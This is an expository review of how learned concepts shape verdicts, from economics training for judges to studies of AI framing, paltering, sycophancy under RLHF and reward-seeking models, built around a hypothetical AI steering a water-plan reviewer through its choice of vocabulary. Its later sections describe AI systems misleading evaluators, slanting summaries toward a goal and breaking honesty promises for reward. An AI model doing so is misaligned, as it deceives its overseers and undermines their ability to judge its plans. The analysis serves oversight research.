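Ash and colleagues (2017) reported that judges picked up economics language from fellow judges who had taken the course, but in 2024 they found little evidence of this. Ash and colleagues (2022) reported that trained judges favoured laxer enforcement of antitrust law, which restricts monopolies. Manne had stressed antitrust when asking corporations for money, but the 2024 estimates are mostly too imprecise to show any effect on antitrust decisions.

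### Concepts, arguments and company

Even if the effects are real, the vocabulary may not have caused them. The judges also heard arguments against regulation from famous people in pleasant surroundings, and the organisers kept sending them material and invitations afterwards. Liberal economists lectured too, but George Priest, a regular instructor, said a liberal who teaches supply and demand is "hardly dangerous", and recalled that Manne kept the liberals to topics they didn't know well.

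Alchian once asked the judges to imagine a capsule that, when crushed, would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he wouldn't crush it, because poor residents who were used to bad air would then have to pay $20 a month more in rent. The example could give a judge the concept of higher rents as a cost of clean air. But it is also one-sided, since Alchian, as quoted, doesn't mention anyone's health.

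Some of the evidence suggests that the concepts themselves influenced the judges' rulings. Conservative voting didn't clearly rise outside economics cases, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable rise. Trained judges also didn't cite opinions by Reagan and Bush appointees more often, though they might have if they had simply joined a political camp. Trial judges who had attended were more likely to be promoted, but only under Republican presidents, so professional networks may have mattered as well as ideas.

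Vocabulary alone can't easily explain the prison sentences. Judges apparently applied what they had learned to criminal law, which the course didn't emphasise. But the same concepts could have made them more lenient, because prison costs taxpayers money, harms families and stops people from working. Ash and colleagues say they couldn't have predicted which way the effect would go. Perhaps the lecturers' examples led judges to think of deterrence first, or judges who wanted to deter crime chose prison because federal law restricted their use of fines.

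Researchers can't use the Manne course to isolate the effect of the concepts, because no other group of judges was given the same lecturers, hotel and facts but a different vocabulary.

### Gains and losses

Robert Carter, a trial judge and self-described social progressive, thought the economists at the course had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy. He did not accept their politics, but he learned a true lesson from them, that social goods have a cost. He admitted that he had never thought this through before, and he began to weigh the cost against the benefit.

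A change in verdicts is a gain if the new verdicts respond better to the considerations that matter, and a loss if they respond worse. Counting the changed verdicts can't reveal which it was. Suppose a judge reviews 100 agency decisions, of which 40 do more harm than good and 60 are sound. These invented figures describe two ways in which a course could change the judge's votes:

| | Harmful decisions rejected | Sound decisions rejected | Total rejected | Correct verdicts |
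|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 20 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 50 | 50 |
| After, if the change is a gain | 36 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 66 | 66 |
| After, if the change is a loss | 20 of 40 | 46 of 60 | 66 | 34 |

Either way, the judge votes against agencies 16 points more often. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask independent experts to assess the agencies' decisions, then check whether trained judges had become better at identifying the harmful ones. But the experts would need a standard of harm, and the course itself taught one such standard. Someone who believes that workers have rights no saving can outweigh would sort the 100 decisions differently.

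Some of the judges' new reasons depend on claims that researchers can test. A judge who chooses prison to deter others assumes that harsher punishment deters crime. Later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does. If so, some of the extra prison sentences may have done more harm than good, even by the standards of the course.

Appeal rates are limited evidence of whether economics training improved judges' decisions. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Baye and Wright found that parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. Those decisions may have been better, or the losing side may have expected the higher court to reason the same way, since by the late 1990s about half of appeals cases had a Manne-trained judge on the panel.

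### A day of finance for utility regulators

In the United States, state commissions set the return that investors in gas and electricity companies may earn. This return is supposed to match what they could get elsewhere at similar risk. In *The Utility of Finance*, Azgad-Tromer and Talley (2017) examined about 840 decisions from the United States and Canada between 2005 and 2016. Commissions allowed an average return of about 10 percent, and very often exactly 10 percent. The margin over safe government bonds grew from about 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, even though utility shares became less risky for most of the period.

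A standard method in finance calculates the return that investors require as

required return = safe rate + beta × market premium,

where beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market, and the market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. With a safe rate of 3 percent, a beta of 0.5 and a premium of 6 points, investors require 6 percent. From 2008, a week-long workshop for regulators included a day on finance that covered this method. Commissions that had sent people only in earlier years, when the workshop didn't cover finance, served as one comparison group.

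After someone from a commission took the day of finance training, the commission allowed utilities returns roughly half a percentage point lower. This result was statistically significant only with controls for features of each utility, such as its size and debt, and even then only marginally in some versions. The change favoured customers over investors, so training in economics doesn't always favour business.

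But the commissions didn't clearly get better at matching returns to risk, which is the purpose of the method. They may have learned that returns were too high without learning how to set the right level. Talley taught the finance day every year, so another teacher might have had a different effect. Azgad-Tromer and Talley warn that following finance theory more closely may not be an improvement, because a commission may have other good reasons to allow high returns, such as to pay for spare generating capacity that makes blackouts less likely.

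## What AI systems do with wording and new concepts

The judges and utility regulators learned from human teachers. Experiments with AI teachers are much shorter, and most test a single step, such as how a model words a summary or whether a reader's opinion changes afterwards.

### Six facts and something to promote

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models describe the same facts differently when they have something to promote. Each of its 160 scenarios included six facts about a decision, three for and three against. A model summarised the facts for the person deciding, once under neutral instructions and once in an institutional role with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan. The facts and their order stayed the same, and the instructions didn't say how to pursue the goal.

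In the insurance scenario, a family might have to pay up to $8,900 a year, and the plan covered care outside its network only in certain emergencies. The neutral summary included a warning that these terms made the family's costs unpredictable. The summary written with the enrolment goal used the phrase "just $8,900" and put the limit on out-of-network care under the heading "Emergency safety net". It also included a claim that this limit kept premiums low, which none of the six facts supported.

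To measure such changes across thousands of summaries, the researchers had another model compare each sentence with the fact it expressed. A sentence scored 1 if its wording favoured the goal, −1 if it worked against the goal, and 0 otherwise. The framing score is the average of these scores, so a summary with ten scored sentences gains 0.2 if two change from neutral to favourable. Each change in the table is the score with a goal minus the score without one, for the least and most affected of 12 model configurations.

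| What the score measures | Smallest change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Including more of the favourable facts than the unfavourable ones | −0.004 | 0.031 |
| Giving more of the text to favourable facts | −0.028 | 0.146 |
| Putting favourable facts before unfavourable ones | 0.035 | 0.171 |
| Leaving out numbers | −0.005 | 0.039 |
| Wording facts in a way that favours the goal | 0.146 | 0.305 |

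The models left out very few facts. They included 98.5 percent of the unfavourable ones when given a goal, compared with 99.6 percent without one. But all 12 configurations shifted their wording towards the goal, by 0.20 on average, and 11 of them reliably moved favourable facts earlier. Pairing each of the three favourable facts with each of the three unfavourable ones gives nine pairs, and the favourable fact came first in about one more of these pairs when the models had a goal.

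The shifts were largest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero in law, perhaps because legal writing has stricter conventions. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were consistently more neutral, though the tests didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Adding an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact cut the framing shift from 0.18 to 0.07 in one small model and from 0.23 to 0.09 in another.

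These scores don't measure how the texts affect readers. In a small check, two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries with the full list of facts. For the 25 pairs with the highest scores, they judged that the summary with the goal gave a better impression than the facts warranted in 28 of 50 judgments, two per pair. For the 25 pairs with the lowest scores, they did so in 7 of 50. The annotators could spot the slant because they had all six facts in plain wording, which the reviewer of the river plan would not have.

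An institution supplied the goal, and a human copywriter with the same brief might have written something similar. The results therefore don't show that a model would slant an account of its own plan without being given a goal. They do suggest that if it did, a check for missing facts would catch very little. The heading "Emergency safety net" classifies a gap in the cover as a protection, which goes further than a flattering adjective would. "Recoverable shortfall" could similarly reclassify a district's missing water.

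### Whether readers change their minds

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. People's attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25 for benefits and 0.27 for harms). These effects are close to the corrected average of 0.22 for framing effects on moral judgements. Only the summaries that stressed harms had a reliable effect on what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

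The two kinds of summary presented different facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of emphasis from the effect of information. It also compared AI summaries with no summary, so a journalist's paragraph might have had the same effect. People who trusted AI more were generally more affected.

In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product three times on five-point scales: after reading the seller's description, after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers had edited real AI summaries to reverse their judgements, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". The summaries therefore differed in their claims as well as their wording.

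On average, attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the AI summary. In the fitted model, a typical summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points if people read it before the reviews and 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones, possibly because ratings were already high after the seller's description and had little room to rise. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when the two sources disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews.

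That result is fairly encouraging for the river reviewer. She will probably hear the AI's account first, but reading the farmers' accounts could still change her mind. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries and reviews used the same everyday words. A farmer who writes that his field went dry in July doesn't directly contradict a report that the season was "adequate", so the reviewer might not notice any conflict.

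Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16 percent of cases, but it had moved their ratings more in about 28 percent. Wang and colleagues measured this by collecting each person's ratings before and after each source. Ranking a source as helpful isn't the same as saying that it changed your mind, so some of the mismatch may come from the question. Many participants had said that they preferred human reviews, but a general distrust of AI apparently didn't stop the summaries from influencing them.

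*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (De Lima, Liu and Yang, 2026) includes a human check that comes closer to testing wording alone. For the FrameRef dataset, a language model rewrote factual claims in five styles, for example by adding that they were "widely acknowledged" or came from an unnamed authority. The researchers asked 120 people to judge, without looking anything up, whether claims were true. Half the claims were false, and people accepted 55 percent of those.

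The style affected how often people accepted false claims, but had no reliable effect on true ones. The evidence for this is weak because the *p*-value was 0.038 and the test assumes independent judgements, even though each person made 20. Readers could also reasonably count an appeal to an unnamed authority as evidence.

When false claims kept their original wording, people accepted 52 percent of those about topics they called unfamiliar and 66 percent of those about topics they called familiar, and they were much more confident about the familiar ones. Feeling familiar with a topic evidently doesn't guarantee the kind of knowledge that protected the basketball fans. After six weeks of lessons, the river reviewer will feel familiar with the river whether or not she has learned to catch mistakes about it.

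### Writing with an AI and arguing with one

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about a debated question with the help of a language model that favoured one side. The model influenced both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. A reviewer who drafts her report on the river plan with the planner's help would be in a similar position, and she might mistake the planner's arguments for her own because she had typed them.

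Liapis and Panagopoulos also mention a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, which reports that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT, and that people adopt a chatbot's words after brief exposure. This shows that AI vocabulary can spread without lessons, but it would take a different kind of test to show whether people also adopt the inferences and attitudes that go with the words.

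The largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots compared reframing with plain information. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with chatbots that were told to use various strategies. Telling the chatbots to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible worked best, and was about 27 percent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Telling them to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the basic instruction.

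Dense information therefore persuaded people more than this kind of reframing did. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so people may have responded to the number of claims rather than their quality. The comparison also isn't evidence against the influence of vocabulary, because dense information can convey a vocabulary too. An AI that spends an hour giving the reviewer accurate figures on supply and cost is also showing her which headings to use.

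### How researchers found AlphaZero's concepts

When the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations and follows the one it rates highest. Inside the program, every position corresponds to a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind a plan would appear as a weighted sum of those numbers that is higher along the preferred continuation than along the rejected ones. They looked for a list of weights, *v*, that solves this problem:

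minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the position after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the position after t moves of a rejected one. The expression ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small sets most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few features. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation must exclude that solution. For a concept that the plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

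Suppose each position had only two numbers, and these were 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation and 1 and 2 in the rejected one. Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy the condition because 3 is greater than 1, while weights of 0 and 1 fail because 1 is less than 2. The first number could therefore reflect the concept behind the plan, but the second could not do so on its own.

This method produces far more candidates than anyone could teach. The researchers tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in the relevant positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27 percent of the remainder because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human games, leaving about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

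Unlike the lessons for grandmasters, the experiment with AI students also had a comparison group. Students that trained on examples of a concept did better on new positions involving it than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so practice alone can't explain what they learned. Practice might explain some of the gains made by the four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who were all among the strongest players in the world. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says only that the results "suggest" an improvement.

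### A lesson that failed

One concept involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept, but not the finer points of the plan. In another puzzle after the lesson, the same player considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because the opponent could keep the extra material. AlphaZero rated the position differently, since the opponent's rook would end up on a bad square.

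The player already had the concepts of space, material and a badly placed rook, but didn't learn from the lesson how much each should count in that position. Schut and colleagues suspect that many differences between AlphaZero and human players are differences in weighting. People learn early to protect the king and hold on to valuable pieces, while AlphaZero gives such rules less weight. A teacher who passes on a concept may therefore also pass on a weighting to the learner, even if neither of them puts a number on it.

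Some of AlphaZero's weights also reflect its own circumstances. It learned by playing against itself, so its evaluations are based on strong replies, and its training didn't reward quick wins. Human players tire, run short of time and face opponents who make mistakes, so they often simplify the position when they are ahead to reduce the risk of an error. Even when AlphaZero's plan is the better one for AlphaZero, a person with two minutes left may do better with a simpler plan.

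The river plan could have the same problem. An AI that adjusts the valves every ten minutes might call a reservoir level "safe" because it can react quickly to a dry spell. The same level might be dangerous for operators who visit the valves twice a day. A reviewer could learn to recognise "safe" levels perfectly without learning that they are safe only while the AI controls the valves.

### New words for machine concepts

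The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, and the concepts had no names. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues describe one of them roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would at least let people refer to such a concept briefly and combine it with others, as English speakers combined "house" with "boat".

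They also think new words help keep people from assuming they already understand a concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network had the human concept of sentiment, but what it had may overlap only partly with that concept. A coined word reminds people that they still have to find out what it means. Drew McDermott advised using labels such as "G0034" for a similar reason.

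Some people expect the problem to disappear because larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably move further from those concepts. Neither prediction is certain. The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many familiar ideas in a new way, so a system can surpass people without many new concepts.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a made-up word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small language model from Google. They trained only the numbers that represent the word, using requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer", each followed by an answer of the intended kind, for example a single sentence.

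After training, the researchers asked the model what the new word meant. They tested its explanation by substituting it for the word in a request and checking whether the answers still changed as intended. The table shows what percentage of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each version closed. Figures above 100 percent mean the model overshot the examples.

| Intended effect | New word | Model's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
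|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |

The explanations usually worked, but Gemma's explanation of the word for frequent use of "like" closed only a third of the gap, even though Gemma responded almost perfectly to the word itself. A model can evidently use a term consistently and still explain it badly. An AI that has defined "adequate" for the river reviewer might likewise sort seasons by a rule that differs from its definition, without intending to deceive her. She could check by applying the definition herself to seasons the AI has already sorted.

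Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the made-up word that produced single-sentence answers, though "a lack answer" hardly means anything to an English speaker. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the typical answer from 37 sentences to 4 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never seen the made-up word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

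"Lack" came from an informal experiment, and the same company made both models, so they may have had similar training data. Still, the result suggests a risk in using one AI to check another's definitions. The second AI might sort every season exactly as the first did because both respond to a word in a way that people don't. A human reader needs to test any definition that the reviewer has to use.

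### What a test of understanding leaves out

In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, John Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model should take an active part in teaching people about itself. In conversation, the model would work out what a person already knows and adapt its explanations. They would judge the model by how well the person understands it afterwards. One way to test that understanding is to ask the person to apply a new concept to cases that the model didn't use in the lesson.

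This is a better test than asking whether an explanation seemed clear, since people can say they understand an explanation they couldn't use. The grandmasters took this kind of test when they solved new puzzles. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such conversations may sacrifice completeness, and consider them less suitable for high-stakes situations where a model might be deceptive.

Suppose the river reviewer correctly judges from the records of twenty new seasons which were "adequate", and so has learned the concept. If the AI never taught her to ask which district went short, the test will not reveal the omission, because it covers only the concepts in the lesson. Testing her on every term the AI uses would have the same limit. To find out what is missing, somebody would have to bring in a concept from outside the AI's vocabulary, such as a farmer's idea of a bad year.

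None of these experiments had people learn a vocabulary from an AI and then judge that AI's plan. The experiments with search pages and product summaries measured people's opinions without teaching them new concepts, while the chess lessons taught new concepts without asking for an independent opinion of AlphaZero's plans. A study of the river reviewer's situation would have to score her understanding separately from her verdict, so that she could get full marks for the concept and still reject the plan.

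## Whether an AI could fix a verdict by its choice of concepts alone

The claim that an AI could fix the river reviewer's verdict by choosing her concepts has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, the AI can choose concepts that lead her to the same verdict however she weighs the considerations she can name, as long as she uses the concepts reasonably. In the weak form, its choice can make one verdict much more likely. Even the weak form would be worrying if true, because an AI that raised each reviewer's chance of approving from 50 to 80 percent would fail to sway some reviewers but still get approval in almost any vote of a large board.

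### Three considerations out of ten

Three considerations favour the river plan and seven count against it. Suppose a vocabulary has words for only three of the ten, and the reviewer approves the plan if most of those three favour it. There are (10 × 9 × 8)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 120 ways to choose the three.

| Considerations named | Number of vocabularies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three for | 1 | Approve |
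| Two for, one against | 3 × 7 = 21 | Approve |
| One for, two against | 3 × 21 = 63 | Reject |
| Three against | 35 | Reject |

So 22 of the 120 vocabularies lead to approval. Without teaching her anything false, an AI could get approval every time by choosing the vocabulary deliberately, compared with 18 percent of the time if it picked one at random.

In 36 of these vocabularies, all three considerations favour the same verdict, so no weighting can change it. The strong claim holds in this model, for both approval and rejection, as long as the reviewer judges by the vocabulary alone. In the other 84, a different weighting could reverse the verdict. For example, a reviewer who cared more about the wetland than about supply and cost together would reject a plan with two named points in its favour.

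Most people would be suspicious of a plan with no drawbacks, so the AI might do better to name one. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sender who chooses which data to show to someone who can't tell how much is missing. The sender does roughly best by making a somewhat inflated claim and showing enough data to resemble what a true claim would produce. If good plans usually have one drawback for every two benefits, the AI should name two benefits and one drawback.

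The model gives every consideration equal weight. It also assumes that the reviewer learns about the plan only through the vocabulary and does not treat its omissions as a warning. If she weighed all ten considerations, she would reject the plan by seven to three. But if the districts badly need the water, approval may be the right verdict, in which case the 98 vocabularies that produce a rejection mislead her.

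Curiosity may not be enough to change her verdict. If the AI names the three favourable considerations and she discovers two of the unfavourable ones herself, she still approves by three to two. The majority disappears only if she finds a third.

Prior knowledge has a similar threshold. Suppose she already knew about the wetland and the farmers' rights, and the AI teaches her three of the other eight considerations. Her prior knowledge leaves only 1 of the 56 possible vocabularies that would lead her to approve, so an AI choosing at random would succeed less than 2 percent of the time, but one choosing deliberately would still succeed every time. If she had also known about the rare droughts, the AI could never succeed.

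She could also demand a more complete list. If the AI must name five considerations, 21 of the 252 possible lists lead to approval, and it can pick one of those. If it must name six, no list leads to approval. However, the AI could reach six by listing one benefit under several names, so she would need to check that the items on the list differ.

### An argument in five premises

These numbers describe an imaginary reviewer. The argument that an AI could fix a real person's verdict needs five premises:

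1. The reviewer needs new concepts to judge the plan.
2. Her verdict depends on which concepts she learns.
3. Several vocabularies, leading to different verdicts, are all truthful and useful.
4. The AI can predict the verdict that each vocabulary leads to.
5. The reviewer has no independent route to what the chosen vocabulary leaves out.

In the river case, the overseer needs concepts that connect the valve settings to words she already has, even though all ten considerations are in ordinary English. She may know what "shortages fall on one district" means without knowing whether a million valve settings would cause that. Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, warns that overseers who lack a model's knowledge may accept plans that look good but have serious consequences. The premise that an overseer needs new concepts is plausible for plans too complicated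 to trace by hand, but false for many ordinary ones.

The evidence that her verdict depends on these concepts is mixed. A single description usually changes opinions little. In one set of news-framing experiments that *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses for comparison, the average effect was 0.10 standard deviations, which would raise approval in a group from 50 to about 54 percent. But choosing which true outcomes to mention moved DeKay's participants by more than 50 points, and choosing which considerations to name is more like choosing outcomes than like changing a word. Studying economics may also have changed the judges' votes, although that estimate depends heavily on how the researchers weighted the cases.

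A critic could accept this but deny that several vocabularies are equally useful. A vocabulary that leaves out who goes short is of little use for deciding how to share water, so a strict standard of usefulness would disqualify many of the 120. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that there is no single correct way to explain or summarise information, but that some ways are bad. If the districts insist that any vocabulary must cover the distribution of shortages, 36 vocabularies remain, and the AI can still choose one of the 3 that lead to approval. If they insist on two of the drawbacks, no remaining vocabulary leads to approval, but the districts would have to know which drawbacks to insist on.

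### Predicting the verdict

Researchers have had language models play survey respondents to test whether AI systems can predict how people will respond to different messages. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas*, simulated people reproduced the pattern of real framing effects well (a correlation of 0.85), but one model's ordinary simulations produced effects that were too large, averaging 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.10. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, likewise found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but not reliably their size.

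The errors go in both directions. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites one study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting headlines, and another in which raw model outputs recovered only 39 percent of the effect measured in experiments at the website Upworthy.

An AI choosing between vocabularies can misjudge the size of their effects and still choose well, because it only needs to know which one is more likely to win approval. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that an AI could do this. In an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, the models that imitated people's answers most realistically weren't much better at predicting what would change those answers. The mismatch between realism and predictive accuracy was larger for behaviour than for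 attitudes.

These studies concern groups of strangers, but an AI that teaches one reviewer for six weeks can see how she responds to each lesson and adjust the next one. The AI also may not need to predict her responses accurately. *The Value of Context* (2024) models a sender who chooses which facts to reveal without knowing exactly how a naive receiver will interpret them, and finds that the sender still has substantial power over the receiver's beliefs.

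### Finding what is missing

The premise that she has no independent route is the easiest to break, because one conversation with a farmer could give her one. She might also treat the AI's silence as a bad sign, and in standard theory that is enough to force full disclosure.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) shows why this can fail when the receiver has only a few options. Suppose a third of plans are worth +4 to the districts, a third +1 and a third −3, and every planner can prove which kind it has. The average is about +0.7, so a reviewer who learns nothing more should approve. If she approves plans without proof, planners with the best plans gain nothing by proving their quality, and planners with bad plans can stay silent too. If she could pay more for better plans, planners with the best plans would have a reason to prove it. She could also get planners to provide proof by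 rejecting any plan that lacks it, but she would have to know what to ask them to prove.

A reviewer sometimes benefits from being unsure what the AI could have hidden. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly promises one test but can secretly run more and show only some of the results. If the sender would gain from selective reporting and the receiver is unsure enough how many extra tests the sender can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the promised test. A reviewer who suspects that the AI tried many vocabularies may similarly become hard to persuade.

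In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), the sender ends up revealing everything it has learned but still influences the receiver by choosing what to learn. Similarly, the AI could hand over every measurement it made without ever having measured deliveries district by district.

The strong claim therefore holds only if the reviewer is confined to the vocabulary, as she would be if she had to fill in a form with three boxes. The weak claim could be true even of a reviewer who is free to visit the farmers but usually has no time.

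### Selection without intent

So far the AI has chosen its vocabulary to get a particular verdict. The way developers train language models could also lead it to favour the same vocabularies without any plan to influence anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the "reward model") learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes answers that the reward model scores highly more common.

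Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. If p₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before training and r(y) is its reward, its probability after training is proportional to

p₀(y) × e^(βr(y)),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Any trait that is more common among highly rewarded answers becomes more common, whether or not anybody wanted it.

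Suppose an untrained AI uses each of the 120 river vocabularies equally often. Reviewers give a reward of 1 when they approve and 0 when they reject. After training, the share of approving vocabularies is 22e^β/(22e^β + 98).

| Strength of training (β) | Share of vocabularies that lead to approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 5 | 97% |

A developer could get a similar result without further training by having the AI draft several explanations and send only the one the reward model scores highest. This could happen without anyone knowing that the wetland is missing. With ten random drafts, the chance that at least one uses an approving vocabulary is 1 − (98/120)¹⁰, or 87 percent. With twenty, it is 98 percent.

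The same formula shows when selection would be harmless. If reviewers noticed and penalised omissions, training would favour fuller vocabularies. If the untrained AI almost always used the same vocabulary, there would be little variation to select from.

A slanted concept can also arise before anyone rewards it. Lena Wang (2026), of the University of Cambridge, argues that prediction models construct their own versions of social concepts, which differ from human ones because developing a model involves unavoidable trade-offs. People may then replace their own concepts with the model's.

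### What training on approval has done so far

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so training on approval can push a model towards the truth or away from it.

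A study of shopping assistants comes closer to the river case because it includes "paltering", the psychologists' term for misleading people with true statements. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models to satisfy users in a simulated shop. Paltering became much more common, and the associated loss in the value of users' decisions nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. But the training also produced plain falsehoods. When one model had information that a product lacked a desirable feature, it claimed that the product had it 68 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. On two broader tests, paltering rose only slightly.

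In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and gave human evaluators three minutes to check each answer. Evaluators approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the answers were no more accurate. With one of the reward models, evaluators accepted 65 percent of wrong answers, up from 41 percent before training.

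Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. The model in training received shortened stories, 86 to 88 percent of which lacked the information needed to answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. They reran only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

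Their result is less reassuring when the reviewer can't see the whole story, since being right was an effective way to win approval from a reviewer who could. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when evaluators see only part of what an AI does, training on their approval can favour behaviour that makes them overestimate its performance. Such training can also lead an AI to do worse work so that evaluators won't underestimate it. In the river case, the AI might drop a good feature of the plan because it couldn't explain the feature in terms the reviewer knew.

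Some models go further and act on what they believe their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. Copies of each version received documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A planner like the late version might pick the vocabulary it expected the reviewer to reward, but the graders in this study were automated and the tests didn't involve teaching anyone.

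Deployed models seem less eager to please than these experiments might suggest. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in only 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 38 percent of those about spirituality. The classifier looked for traits such as unearned praise and unwillingness to disagree. An AI could avoid all of these and still teach a vocabulary that favours its plan. None of the studies here measured whether training a model on approval changes which concepts it teaches.

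### Whether an honest teacher can avoid the problem

An honest AI also has to choose a vocabulary, because it can't teach everything. If it chose at random, the verdict would depend on luck. *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) argues that nobody can design concepts from a standpoint outside the social practices that sustain them, which suggests that the AI has no neutral vocabulary to choose. But leaving things out isn't wrong in itself. Kitsik gives the example of rounding the time for someone who asks, which nobody could reasonably resent.

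An honest teacher can avoid choosing a vocabulary because of the verdict it leads to. One test is whether the AI would have taught the same concepts if they had counted against its plan. Asking the AI won't settle this, since training may have made it favour certain concepts without giving it any reason to think that it does. The districts could instead have it explain many plans, some its own and some a rival's, and compare the headings it uses for the two groups.

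Barnes describes a way of choosing concepts that doesn't refer to approval. It looks for written instructions that people consider plausible in advance and that predict known cases. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with white pixels at the bottom" fit the photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible, and it still works for a husky on grass.

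The AI could choose its river concepts by how well they help a person predict past seasons. The concept "adequate" would be bad for predicting whose fields dried out, but perfect for predicting whether total deliveries met total demand. Somebody still has to decide what the concepts should predict, and the districts have a better claim to do that than the AI. Barnes also admits that the instructions might be too long for anyone to read, and that words might not convey everything the model has learned.

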